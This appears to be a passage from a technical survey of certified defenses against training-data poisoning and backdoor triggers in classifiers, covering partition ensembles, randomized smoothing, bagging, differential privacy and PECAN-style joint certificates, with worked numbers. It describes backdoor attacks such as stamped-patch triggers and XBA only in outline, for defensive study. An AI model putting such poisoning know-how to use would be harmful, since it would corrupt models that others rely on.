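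The experiments covered six datasets. The strongest ensemble, which combines these costs with overlapping training sets, certified half of its test predictions against changes to 1% of the training data on two small datasets of about 2,600 examples each. The certified predictions stayed within 15% of the true house price on one dataset and within three years of the true life expectancy on the other.

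### How many flips each base model withstands

EnsembleCert, a method by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, replaces the assumption that one poisoned example is enough to control a base model's vote. It works for classifiers with any number of labels but covers only label flips. For each partition and each label, it first computes how many flips in that partition it takes to make the base model give that label, as explained in the section "Checking the training of a neural network". It then finds the smallest total number of flips that would change the result of the vote.

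With more than two labels, adding up the fewest flips needed to switch models to the runner-up can overstate the radius. Suppose five base models vote on the truck, four for "truck" and one for "bird". DPA's formula gives a radius of 1. Say the most fragile "truck" model takes three flips to answer "bird", and the next one takes five. Switching both to "bird" takes eight flips. But the second model might take only four flips to answer "ship". Seven flips would then leave two votes for "truck", two for "bird" and one for "ship", and "bird" would win the tie. If no attack needs fewer flips, the radius is 6.

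This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one picks items with different weights and values. In each partition, the attacker has a few options and can use at most one. Switching a vote from the winner to the rival reduces the margin by two, and switching it from the winner to a third label, or from a third label to the rival, reduces it by one. The attacker wants to close the margin with the fewest changes to the training data.

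Checking every combination would take time exponential in the number of partitions. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that it is enough to find, for each rival label, the smallest attack that lets it overtake the current winner. An attack that puts a third label ahead of both still counts, because it changes the prediction. The remaining problem can be solved step by step, in time that grows with the square of the number of partitions. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took about 5 seconds with 50 partitions and just under two minutes with 500.

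### How finely to split the data

Plain vote counting favors splitting the data finely, as Levine and Feizi's results with trusted images showed. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found the opposite trend once they counted the flips:

| Dataset | Few partitions | Median radius (flipped labels) | Many partitions | Median radius (flipped labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 219 | 1,000 | 173 |
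| MNIST | 12 | 356 | 1,200 | 82 |

These results hold under narrow conditions. The attacker can flip labels but not change images. The base models are neural networks in the limit of infinite width, where training reduces to a form of regression with an exact formula. Their inputs are the features that SS-DPA's shared network learned from unlabeled images. A strong regularization penalty keeps the models from fitting individual labels closely.

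The regularization penalty matters most. With a weak penalty, a few flips could change a base model even when its partition was large, and the median radius on CIFAR-10 grew almost in proportion to the number of partitions. This trend reversed between penalties of 1 and 5. The table uses a penalty of 100 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for MNIST, where the trend reversed at a much lower value.

The table also isn't evidence that few partitions give the largest certificates overall, because SS-DPA reaches a median of 392 with the same features and 1,000 partitions of CIFAR-10, well above 219. Mohgaonkar and colleagues take their median over correctly classified images only, which can only raise it, so the gap under a matching definition would be at least as large. The low figure of 173 is probably due more to strongly regularized regression performing poorly with 50 labels per partition than to fine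 splitting itself.

Splitting the data likely still wastes robustness when the learner is stable. Hammoudeh and Lowd argue this for nearest-neighbor models, which answer from the most similar training examples. If one such model using all the data withstands $R$ changes, then each of $T$ models using a separate share of the data withstands about $R/T$. An attacker has to corrupt only about half of the $T$ models, so the ensemble withstands about $R/2$. Their experiments fit this argument. A single nearest-neighbor model certified far fewer predictions than the ensembles did, but its largest radii were much larger, five times as large on a weather dataset.

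Mohgaonkar and colleagues found the same when they compared single models with ensembles of the same kind of model. On CIFAR-10, one model trained on all the labels kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, while vote counting with 1,000 partitions cannot certify more than 500 flips. On MNIST 1-versus-7, a single regression model still had about 80% certified accuracy at the budget where the best ensemble of regression models had dropped to zero.

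The best number of partitions therefore depends on what the defender can prove about one base model. For label flips and very wide networks, the defender can compute exactly how many changes a model withstands, and a few partitions or none may be best. Neither Hammoudeh and Lowd nor Mohgaonkar and colleagues know of an efficient general way to count how many inserted or altered images an ordinary neural network withstands. Without such a count, a defender still has to split the data finely to certify a large radius against an attacker who inserts stamped images.

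## Proof by randomizing the training data or the training process

Vote counting works because each training example reaches only a few base models. In randomized smoothing, the developer makes many copies of the training data, adds different random noise to each, trains a model on each copy, and predicts the models' most frequent answer. Every model may be trained on some poisoned data. But if the noise is large compared with the attacker's changes, noisy copies of the clean training set look much like noisy copies of the poisoned one, so any given answer is about as frequent in both cases. If one answer is frequent enough, no small change to the data can make another answer more frequent.

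Researchers first used smoothing to protect a trained classifier against small changes to a test image. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues noticed that the proof works for any function with a yes-or-no output. They treated "train on this dataset, then classify this picture" as one function and added the noise to the dataset. They say this gave the first certificates for individual predictions against any type of poisoning. In *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020), Rosenfeld adds that the choice of noise determines which kind of poisoning the proof covers.

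### A two-class example

Suppose every training image shows a truck or a bird, and an attacker can change only the labels. The developer trains many models, flipping each label with probability 0.2 before each run, and 90% of the models classify a certain test image as a truck. The proof must bound how far that 90% could fall if the attacker had flipped one label before the random flips.

That label has its clean value in 80% of the noisy training sets if the developer starts from the clean labels, but in only 20% if the developer starts from the attacked labels. The attack therefore makes each noisy set with the clean value a quarter as likely, and each noisy set with the other value four times as likely.

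The developer doesn't know which noisy sets lead to which answer, so the proof takes the worst case, in which the "truck" answers come as far as possible from the sets that become rarer. Those sets account for 80 of the 90 percentage points. The other 10 points have to come from sets that become more common. After the attack, the share of "truck" is at least

$$\frac{80\%}{4} + 4 \times 10\% = 60\%.$$

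"Truck" still has a majority, so the prediction is certified against one flipped label. With two flips, the share of noisy sets that keep both clean values falls from 64% to 4%, while the share that keeps exactly one stays at 32%. In the worst case the share of "truck" is $4\% + 26\% = 30\%$, so the prediction is not certified against two flips.

The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, proves that the worst case comes from assigning the winning answer to outcomes in order of how much rarer the attack makes them, starting with those it makes rarer by the largest factor. The resulting certificate is black-box, meaning that it uses only the 90% figure and nothing about how the models learn.

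If the developer flips labels with probability 0.4 instead, each flip by an attacker changes the odds of a noisy set by a factor of only 1.5. A 90% share then certifies the prediction against ten flips. But models trained on such noisy labels agree less often, so the share would probably be lower. All the methods in this section have to balance the protection from stronger noise against the loss of accuracy.

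### Random label flips without training thousands of models

Rosenfeld and colleagues use a simpler formula for the radius. If the noise flips each label with probability $q$ and the winning answer has probability $p$, the prediction withstands $r$ flipped labels as long as

$$r \le \frac{\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\log\big(\tfrac{q}{1-q}\big)}.$$

For $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.4$ this gives six flips, compared with ten from the exact calculation. The exact method generally certifies about twice as many flips, but it requires a lot of computation in advance.

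The larger cost would be training a model for every draw of the noise. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this by letting only a linear model learn from the labels. A fixed network first turns each image into a short list of numbers, its features. Least-squares regression on those features then gives a test image a score that is just a weighted sum of the training labels,

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i,$$

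where $y_i$ is 1 for a truck and 0 for a bird. The model answers "truck" if the score is at least one half.

The weights $\alpha_i$ depend only on the images, so they stay the same when labels flip. Under random flips, the score is a sum of independent random terms, and Chernoff's inequality bounds the probability that the sum is far from its average. The developer can therefore bound the chance of the opposite answer with a short calculation, without training on noisy labels, and the resulting certificate has no failure probability.

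This only works if the suspect labels do not influence the features or the weights. Rosenfeld and colleagues used features from networks trained without those labels, but they set the strength of the regression's penalty term from an estimate of the label noise, which is calculated from the suspect labels. An attacker's flips could therefore shift the weights slightly, and the derivation doesn't account for this. A developer who wants a strict proof should fix the penalty beforehand.

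On CIFAR-10, with features learned from unlabeled images and $q = 0.12$, certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flipped labels and stayed above 10%, the accuracy of random guessing, up to 427 flipped labels.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish. Against an undefended model, they could change the answer on more than 99% of test images with at most 23 flips each. The smoothed model had 81.3% certified accuracy at 23 flips. The noise in that experiment flipped only one label in 10,000 on average, so most draws changed no labels. At that noise level, the formula certifies 23 flips only if the opposite answer has a probability below about $10^{-184}$. Sampling cannot establish a bound that small, so Rosenfeld and colleagues calculated it directly, which required high-precision arithmetic.

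### Bagging: small random samples that usually miss the poison

To cover changes to images as well as labels, a developer can randomize which examples each model sees. Bagging is an old technique in which each base model trains on a random sample of the data and the models vote. Jia and colleagues proved that it withstands poisoning. Let $n$ be the number of training examples and $k$ the size of each sample, drawn with replacement. If an attacker modifies $r$ examples, a sample misses all of them with probability

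$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{n}\right)^k.$$

The proof takes the worst case for every other sample, so that each one costs the winning answer a vote and gives the runner-up one. If the winner has probability $p_1$ and the runner-up $p_2$, the prediction is safe when

$$p_1 - p_2 > 2\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{r}{n}\right)^k\right].$$

If an attacker modifies 100 of MNIST's 60,000 training images and each model trains on a random sample of 100, about 85% of the samples contain no modified images. The winning class then needs a lead of about 31 percentage points over the runner-up. Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models this way and certified 91.1% accuracy when an attacker could modify, insert or delete 100 examples.

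A smaller $k$ makes more samples clean but gives each model less to learn from. With samples of 30, a lead of 10 points would be enough on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues used samples of 500 by default. At that size even unanimous models certify at most 69 modified images, so the method cannot certify a prediction against the attack with 75 stamped images. The researchers then took features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and reduced the samples to 100, which significantly raised certified accuracy. With samples of 100, a lead of 28 points covers 75 modified images. The guarantee assumes that nobody poisoned the pretrained network.

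Unlike DPA, bagging doesn't need deterministic training, because the probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ can account for randomness in training. Jia and colleagues also proved that their radius is the largest possible without assumptions about the base models.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, extended the proof to other ways of drawing samples, such as picking each example independently. With large datasets and samples, the required lead is nearly the same for every sampling method. They describe their radius for bagging as tighter than the one Jia and colleagues derived, but the two differ only by two rounding terms, each smaller than $1/n^k$ and far too small to matter. Their practical suggestions are more useful. Small samples often contain too many examples of one class, and models trained on them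 tend to predict that class, so they rebalance each sample during training. If the developer knows that some data is clean, every model can train on all of it, and only the suspect data needs sampling.

Jia and colleagues compared bagging with two earlier approaches on MNIST 1-versus-7. At 50 poisoned examples, bagging had 96.95% certified accuracy and the other two had zero. One of them randomly flips every pixel and label in the training set, so its poisoning budget is measured in changed values, and replacing a single image uses 785 of them (784 pixels and a label). The other is differentially private training, covered below.

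### What 1,000 models can prove

The proof for bagging uses the exact probability of each answer over all $n^k$ possible samples. That is too many to train a model on each, so the developer trains a limited number of models and estimates the probabilities from their votes.

Suppose the stamped truck from the earlier sections gets the same vote shares, 56% for "truck" and 24% for "bird", but now from 1,000 bagged models. The true probabilities could be somewhat different. A Clopper-Pearson interval gives the range of probabilities that are compatible with a vote count at a chosen confidence level. Jia and colleagues allow a 0.1% chance that any radius is wrong across the whole test set. Divided among 10,000 test images and ten labels, this allows each bound a failure probability of one in 100 million. At that level, "truck" has a probability of at least about 47% and "bird" of at most about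 32%, so the usable lead shrinks from 32 points to about 15.

The table shows the effect for CIFAR-10 with samples of 200 images, the size of a DPA partition in the earlier example.

| Attacker's changes | Radius if the probabilities were known exactly | Radius from 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| Modified images only | 43 | 19 |
| Inserted images only | 69 | 34 |
| Deleted images only | 96 | 40 |

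With the same vote shares, DPA certified 39 insertions or deletions from 250 models, with no failure probability. Bagging would do better against insertions if the probabilities were exact, because an inserted image lands in samples at random, while DPA's proof must allow for it hitting a partition whose model votes for the winner. Sampling error cancels this advantage here. Training more models narrows the intervals and raises the radius, but the compute grows in proportion to the number of models.

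The certificate applies to a classifier that averages the votes of infinitely many models, which no one can run. Jia and colleagues guarantee that, with probability at least 99.9%, every radius they report is correct for that classifier. If the intervals for the top two labels overlap, the procedure abstains. A second developer who trains another 1,000 models on the same data might therefore have to abstain on a picture that the first developer certified.

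### Noise on the images, followed by denoising

Some attackers can only make small changes to images, as in clean-label attacks. Gaussian noise, which adds a random number from a bell curve to each pixel value, suits this case. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $p$ a lower bound on the winner's probability. The radius is

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, for example 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. This radius limits the total size of the changes over all training images.

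Models learn poorly from very noisy images, so Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, denoise the images before training. They add noise to the whole training set, then pass it through a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into natural-looking ones. They repeat this for each model they train and take a vote over the models' predictions. Denoising doesn't weaken the proof, because the proof allows any processing after the noise is added, but the attacker must not be able to tamper with the diffusion model.

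Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models at 15 seconds each, which amounts to 1.7 days on one graphics card. Accuracy on clean images ranged from 92% with little noise to 58% with heavy noise. When they adapted a pretrained model, they report a drop of only 0.5% at a certified radius of 0.1.

That radius is too small to cover the CIFAR-10 backdoor, whose pattern, stamped on 75 images, can move the training set by a distance of up to 45. Even if all 10,000 models agreed, the radius at 99.9% confidence would be about $3.2\sigma$. The strongest noise in Hong and colleagues' attack tests was $\sigma = 1$, which gives a radius less than a tenth of the distance the backdoor can move the training set.

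The measured protection was much better than the certified protection. Hong and colleagues ran seven clean-label attacks. The success rate of one fell from 100% against the undefended model to 4% at $\sigma = 0.1$, while accuracy fell from 93.5% to 93.3%. They found that a single noisy training run could be enough to stop such attacks, but one run can't support a certificate, and a stronger attack might get through.

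If the attacker changes many images, each by a limited amount, noise over the whole training set has to grow with the square root of the number of changed images. Rose and Oprea reduce the noise they need by combining it with bagging, so that each model sees only a few altered images. Their method gives the same certificate as Jia and colleagues' when the attacker can replace images freely, and a larger one when the change per image is small. On MNIST, the gain was substantial for changes of size 1 per image but nearly vanished at size 2. Random label noise helped only on two-class tasks. Rose and Oprea suggest this is because the label is the only guidance a model gets from each example, so noise there does the most damage.

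### Differential privacy as a defense against poisoning

Developers can also put the randomness into the training algorithm. Differential privacy was designed to protect people whose records are in a dataset, by limiting how much any one record can change the distribution of results. A randomized training algorithm $\mathcal{M}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set $S$ of possible models,

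$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[\mathcal{M}(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that changing one example has little effect on the probability of any outcome. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) showed in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* that this also limits poisoning. When $\delta = 0$, changing one example multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so changing $k$ examples multiplies it by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. This property is called group privacy.

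Suppose a private algorithm with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$ produces a model that answers "bird" 10% of the time and "truck" otherwise. After $k$ changes to the training data, "bird" has probability at most $0.1 \times e^{0.1k}$, which stays below one half for up to 16 changes. "Truck" therefore remains the most likely answer and is certified at a radius of 16.

Ma and colleagues bounded the attacker's expected cost, which measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants, rather than certifying individual predictions. If $\delta = 0$ and the cost is never negative, changing $k$ training examples leaves the expected cost at no less than $e^{-k\varepsilon}$ times its original value. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an attacker must change at least 7 examples to halve the expected cost and 24 to cut it to a tenth. If $\delta$ is above zero, the guarantee is weaker, and a finite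 number of changes may bring the expected cost to zero.

The exponential factor makes the bound useless for larger attacks. Jia and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.3$ in the comparison on MNIST 1-versus-7, so at 50 changes the factor is $e^{-15}$, or about 0.0000003, and the bound on accuracy is practically zero. The model itself may still be accurate. Ma and colleagues attacked two private learners and found that the attacks worked once the attacker could change enough examples, but less well than the theory allows, so private learners seem to resist poisoning better than this bound can show.

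### Private gradient descent and an error in its certificate

The most common private training algorithm for neural networks is DP-SGD. Ordinary training repeatedly computes a gradient for each example in a small batch, which gives the change in the model's parameters that would best fit that example, and then moves the parameters accordingly. DP-SGD makes three changes to each step:

1. Put each training example in the batch independently, with a small probability $q$.
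2. Shorten any example's gradient that is longer than a fixed limit, so that no example can pull harder than that.
3. Add up the gradients and add Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ times the limit.

*Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023) used DP-SGD to certify individual predictions. It analyzed the combined effect of $r$ changed examples on one training step instead of multiplying by $e^{\varepsilon}$ for each changed example, which gave much larger certified radii.

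*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena et al., 2026) identifies a mistake in that analysis. A theorem the analysis relies on requires that the sum of gradients move by at most the length limit between datasets that differ in up to $r$ examples. The limit guarantees this only when the datasets differ in one example. If $r$ poisoned examples all land in the same batch and their gradients point in the same direction, the sum can move by $r$ times that limit.

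The corrected bound therefore treats the noise as $\sigma / r$ instead of $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 3$ and $r = 10$ changed examples, the effective noise is 0.3. The original and corrected bounds agree when $r = 1$. A larger radius computed with the original bound is unproven, although the prediction may still be safe. Attack experiments would not have revealed the mistake.

The corrected bound is valid but too pessimistic, because it assumes that any batch with a poisoned example contains all $r$ of them. In Saxena and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, each batch had about 128 of the 50,000 images. With ten poisoned images, about 2.5% of batches contain at least one, and almost none contain all ten. Saxena and colleagues use the actual distribution of the number of poisoned examples in a batch, calculate the smallest valid $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$, and combine the training steps numerically.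 The result is the best possible black-box certificate for DP-SGD against an attacker who adds or removes examples.

They compared this certificate with DPA, using the same pretrained network for both. DPA used 100 partitions on CIFAR-10 and 100 to 200 on MNIST, and DP-SGD made eight passes over the data. They note that at these settings each step behaves almost like plain Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma/q$. The CIFAR-10 radius, in added or removed examples, can therefore be estimated by hand for an image on which only two labels get votes. This estimate ignores sampling error for DP-SGD.

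| Share of models that give the winning answer | DP-SGD, eight passes | DPA, 100 partitions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 26 | 39 |
| 99% | 48 | 48 |
| 99.9% | 64 | not possible with 100 votes |
| 100% | no fixed limit | 49 |

DPA certifies a larger radius when the models agree moderately, while the DP-SGD radius can exceed half the number of partitions if nearly all models agree. Which one certifies more in practice also depends on the models' accuracy. Each DP-SGD model is trained on all 50,000 images with heavy noise, and each DPA model on about 500 images without noise. Longer training reduces the DP-SGD radius, because poisoned examples can influence the model again on every pass. Certification with DP-SGD also requires training many private models and checking $R+1$ mixtures of additions and removals for a budget of $R$.

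Saxena and colleagues show that DPA fits the same framework when viewed as picking one of the $N$ partitions at random and training on it. An attacker who changes $R$ partitions then alters the outcome with probability $R/N$, which gives the usual vote margin. In their theorem, a substituted example counts as one change, but under Levine and Feizi's hash it should count as two. The theorem is correct for additions and removals, which they count in their experiments.

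## Proofs that also cover a trigger in the test input

The certificates described so far compare two training sets on one fixed test input. A backdoor attacker also changes the test input, so it matters whether a certificate is for the clean input or the one with the trigger.

Suppose an attacker has inserted 30 poisoned images, and a DPA ensemble (one vote per part of the data) classifies the truck image with the pattern in its corner. If the ensemble predicts "truck" with a radius of 39, the attack has failed on this image. If it predicts "bird" with a radius of 39, the certificate is just as valid, and it proves that an ensemble trained on clean data would also have predicted "bird". In that case, the pattern is enough to cause the error without the poison.

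Some triggers might fool even a clean model, though a small black-and-white square probably won't make one mistake a truck for a bird. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) describes XBA, an attack on malware detectors. The attacker picks the features that matter most to the detector, gives them particular values in some harmless training programs, and later gives a malicious program the same values. Some of those values may look harmless even to a detector that never saw poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues report that XBA and the BadNets patch attack each broke both DPA and defenses that certify only against changes to the test input.

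Training-only certificates still have some use against backdoors. A developer who has good reason to think that clean models ignore small patches can certify an image that contains the trigger and learn a lot from a large radius. But the developer has to certify each image after the trigger arrives, because there are too many possible triggers to test in advance: a 3×3 color patch in one fixed corner can take about $10^{65}$ values.

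A joint certificate starts from the clean picture $x$ and covers both changes at once:

$$f(D', x') = f(D, x) \quad \text{whenever } d(D, D') \le R \text{ and } \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \rho.$$

Here $R$ limits the changes to the training data and $\rho$ limits the size of the trigger. Setting $\rho = 0$ gives the definition used so far, and setting $R = 0$ gives ordinary robustness to changed test inputs. Proving the joint guarantee is therefore at least as hard as proving either one alone, and no method can certify a larger trigger when the training data may be poisoned than when it is clean.

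The argument about what a defender learns from poisoned data also applies here. Suppose the defender certifies a prediction for a picture containing the trigger, using the poisoned training set. If the certified budgets cover the attacker's changes to both the training data and the picture, the prediction is the same one a clean model would give for the clean picture. Saxena and colleagues note that several defenses described as certified against backdoors do not cover joint changes, so it is worth checking which definition a paper uses.

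### Noise on every training image

The most direct approach extends randomized smoothing to the test picture. *RAB* (2020), by Weber, Xu and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise to every training image. To cover a trigger as well, the developer adds noise to the test picture and treats the training set and the test picture as one long list of numbers. The Gaussian radius from the previous section then applies to the whole list. If the attacker moves $m$ training images by up to $\varepsilon$ each and the test picture by up to $\rho$, the answer is safe when

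$$\sqrt{m\,\varepsilon^2 + \rho^2} < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $p$ is a lower bound on the winner's share. Rose and Oprea use RAB in this form as a baseline.

RAB's certificates on MNIST are far too small to cover the attack in the same experiment. The attack used a one-pixel trigger of size 1 and poisoned a tenth of the training images. At $\sigma = 1$, accuracy was 99.7% on both clean and stamped images, and certified accuracy was 97.4% at a distance of 1 and 72.6% at a distance of 2. But that distance combines the changes across the whole training set, so a distance of 2 covers only four images changed by 1 each. A tenth of the training set is more than a thousand images, even if the task uses only two of the ten digits, and poisoning them moves the data by a distance of over 30.

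More noise doesn't fix this. Doubling $\sigma$ to 2 lowered certified accuracy at a distance of 2 from 72.6% to 54.0%. The noise also has to grow with the square root of the number of poisoned images, so covering 1,000 images, each changed by a distance of 1, would take $\sigma \approx 10$ even if 99.9% of the models agreed. That is ten times the full range of pixel values, which run from 0 to 1.

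In the same year, Binghui Wang and others proposed a similar defense that uses discrete noise. Zhang and colleagues describe both this defense and RAB as less effective than BagFlip, which is covered next.

Cert-SSB (2025) fits the noise level to each picture, since some remain recognizable under far more noise than others. This complicates the proof because the Gaussian formula compares two inputs under the same noise. If the noise depends on the picture, an attacker who alters the picture can alter the noise too. The standard radius then no longer applies, so Cert-SSB needs its own certification step. Fitting the noise can improve accuracy at a given radius, but it doesn't remove the square-root growth.

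### Random samples with random flips

BagFlip (2022), an earlier method by the three researchers behind PECAN, avoids showing every poisoned image to every model. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of $k$ training examples, as in bagging.
2. Replace each pixel value and each label in the sample with a random value, with a fixed probability, and train a model.
3. Replace values in the test picture in the same way and record the model's answer.
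4. Repeat many times and take the most frequent answer.

The budget has three parts: the number of poisoned examples, the number of values changed in each (the label counts as one), and the number of values changed in the test picture. If a sample happens to contain $c$ poisoned examples with up to $s$ changed values each, and the trigger changes up to $t$ values, the attacked input to the procedure differs from the clean one in at most

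$$c\,s + t$$

values. The proof weighs each $c$ by its probability. In the earlier MNIST example, with 100 poisoned images and samples of 100, about 85% of the samples have $c = 0$, and there the random flips only need to hide the trigger. In RAB, $c$ is always the full number of poisoned images.

Counting changed values works well for patches, because turning a pixel from black to white adds no more to the count than a slight change does. It works poorly for faint changes to the whole picture, which alter nearly every value.

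Rose and Oprea point out that BagFlip treats the label as one more feature, so pixels and labels must have the same number of possible values and the same chance of flipping. With black-and-white pixels and ten digit classes, it can't cover wrong labels. They also found that BagFlip's proof assumes the learner knows which examples were in its sample. The actual learners don't use that information, so they may withstand more than the certificate shows.

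BagFlip also needs thousands of models, and its noise lowers accuracy on some datasets. Its failure probability covers only a planned number of predictions, after which the developer has to train a new set of models. Zhang and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to deployment.

### Checking each base model against triggers

PECAN removes the randomness by combining DPA with evasion certificates, an existing kind of proof that no allowed change to a given test picture alters a trained network's prediction. Zhang and colleagues use CROWN-IBP, which calculates bounds on the network's outputs over all allowed versions of the picture. It sometimes fails to certify a prediction that is in fact safe.

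PECAN trains its networks exactly as DPA does. For a test picture, it then tries to certify each network's answer against all triggers up to the chosen size. A network without a proof abstains. Let $N_1$ be the number of certified votes for the winner, $N_2$ the number for the runner-up, and $N_3$ the number of abstentions. The certified radius, in inserted or deleted training examples, is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N_1 - N_2 - N_3 - \mathbb{1}[\text{runner-up wins ties}]}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

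The formula subtracts the abstentions because, in the worst case, the trigger turns all of them into votes for the runner-up. Poison in the training data can then corrupt the networks that passed the check, one network per inserted or deleted example.

Suppose that for an unstamped truck, 140 of 250 networks vote "truck", 60 vote "bird" and 50 vote for other labels. If every network passed the check, the radius would be 39, the same as for DPA. If 20 of the "truck" networks fail it, the radius is $(120 - 60 - 20 - 1)/2$, which rounds down to 19. Each "truck" network that fails lowers the radius by one, because the attacker could turn its vote to "bird" with the trigger alone. If 40 of them fail, there is no certificate. Each failure among the 50 networks that vote for other labels lowers the radius by half as much before rounding, and failures among the "bird" networks don't lower it.

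Larger triggers make more networks fail, so the poisoning radius shrinks as the trigger grows. The count also keeps DPA's worst-case assumption that one poisoned example can control the vote of the network trained on it. Relaxing that assumption would require a bound on how much poison can change a network during training, which is the goal of *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024).

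Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and EMBER, a malware dataset. They report that it matched or beat BagFlip and computed certificates in seconds where BagFlip took hours. Against real attacks, PECAN cut the average success rate from 90.24% to 0.67% for BadNets and from 66.37% to 2.19% for XBA. The existing empirical defenses they tried did not stop XBA even when only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned. These success rates measure how often the attacker got the wanted label. They are not certified accuracy, and a low rate doesn't imply that the ensemble usually gave the right answer.

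Zhang and colleagues also contrast PECAN with certified detection. CBD (2023), by Xiang and others, uses a small set of clean examples to decide whether a finished classifier contains a backdoor. This could help a developer who bought a model from someone else, whereas PECAN requires control over training. Zhang and colleagues consider detection the easier task, and CBD's certified detection rates are higher than PECAN's certified accuracy. But the two numbers measure different things, and a detector doesn't guarantee any particular prediction.

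### One model for each group of pixels

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2024), in *Provable Robustness against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, divide the features, rather than the training examples, among the base models. Each model trains on every image but uses only its own group of pixels, and the models vote on the label.

The proof again counts changed votes. A 3×3 pattern in a fixed corner changes nine pixels. Each pixel belongs to one group, so the pattern affects at most nine base models across training and the test picture combined. A lead of 19 votes is therefore enough to guarantee the prediction. Unlike the guarantees of the methods above, this one holds even if the attacker stamps every training picture.

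The defense covers a narrower set of attacks, in which the attacker stamps a small, fixed pattern on correctly labeled pictures and does nothing else. Every base model uses all the labels, so one wrong label can affect all of them. An inserted picture can too, and Zhang and colleagues note that the method covers only modified examples. The method also can't handle a patch whose position varies between pictures, because the changed positions add up over all pictures. The guarantee therefore excludes the dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10 and the clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues, which slightly distorts whole images before stamping them.

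### Adding test-time noise to DPA

Two papers from 2026 replace these separate proofs with general recipes for combining sources of randomness. Saxena and colleagues do this with privacy profiles, the curves that give the smallest valid $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$ in differential privacy. They had already described DPA as a random choice of one of the $N$ partitions. They now add Gaussian noise to the test picture. If the noise alone has privacy profile $\delta_{\text{noise}}(\varepsilon)$ for triggers up to a chosen size, and the attacker changes the data in $R$ partitions, the combined profile is

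$$\delta_{\text{joint}}(\varepsilon) = \frac{R}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{R}{N}\right)\delta_{\text{noise}}(\varepsilon).$$

With probability $R/N$, the randomly chosen partition is one the attack changed, and the proof gives no guarantee for that model. Otherwise the model is the same as before the attack, so only the trigger can affect its prediction, and the noise limits that effect.

For two labels, the formula gives the largest trigger that a prediction withstands. Let $p$ be the winner's share of the votes over all partitions and noise draws, and let $a = R/N$. After the attack, the winner's share is at least

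$$(1-a)\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1-p}{1-a}\right) - \frac{\rho}{\sigma}\right).$$

The prediction is certified if this is above one half. The table gives the resulting limits on the trigger for 100 partitions, in multiples of the noise $\sigma$ and ignoring sampling error.

| Changed partitions | Largest trigger, winner has 90% | Largest trigger, winner has 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.28σ | 2.33σ |
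| 10 | 1.08σ | 2.15σ |
| 20 | 0.83σ | 1.92σ |
| 30 | 0.50σ | 1.62σ |
| 40 | none | 1.16σ |

Poisoned partitions and the trigger both use up the same lead, but the first few poisoned partitions have little effect on the size of the largest trigger the proof covers. At 99%, changing ten partitions reduces that size by only 8%. The limit is low mainly because the developer can't raise the noise level $\sigma$ far without making the test picture unrecognizable.

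Unlike RAB and BagFlip, this method doesn't add noise to the training data, so the developer can train the 100 models once and reuse them for any number of predictions. Each prediction only needs new noise on the test picture. The same framework also combines DP-SGD, the private training algorithm from the previous section, with noise on the test picture by computing their joint privacy profile numerically.

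### Bounding the distance between noisy datasets

Rose and Oprea combine more kinds of randomness: random sampling of the training data, noise on the sampled images, optional noise on the labels, and noise on the test image. Exact worst-case calculations in the style of Neyman and Pearson become very hard for such mixtures, because bagging alone gives $n^k$ possible samples. Rose and Oprea avoid these calculations by building on *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*, in which Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues (2020) proved robustness to changed test inputs.

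An f-divergence is a measure of how different two probability distributions are. In this case, one distribution describes the noisy samples that come from clean data and a clean test picture, and the other describes those from attacked data and a stamped picture. If the two are close enough, no model can give very different answers on them. The most useful family here is the hockey-stick divergence. For any number $\beta > 0$, let $H_\beta$ be the largest possible value of

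$$P_{\text{clean}}(A) - \beta\,P_{\text{attacked}}(A)$$

over all sets of outcomes $A$. If the winner has share $p$ before the attack, its share afterwards is at least $(p - H_\beta)/\beta$. The developer may use whichever $\beta$ gives the best bound.

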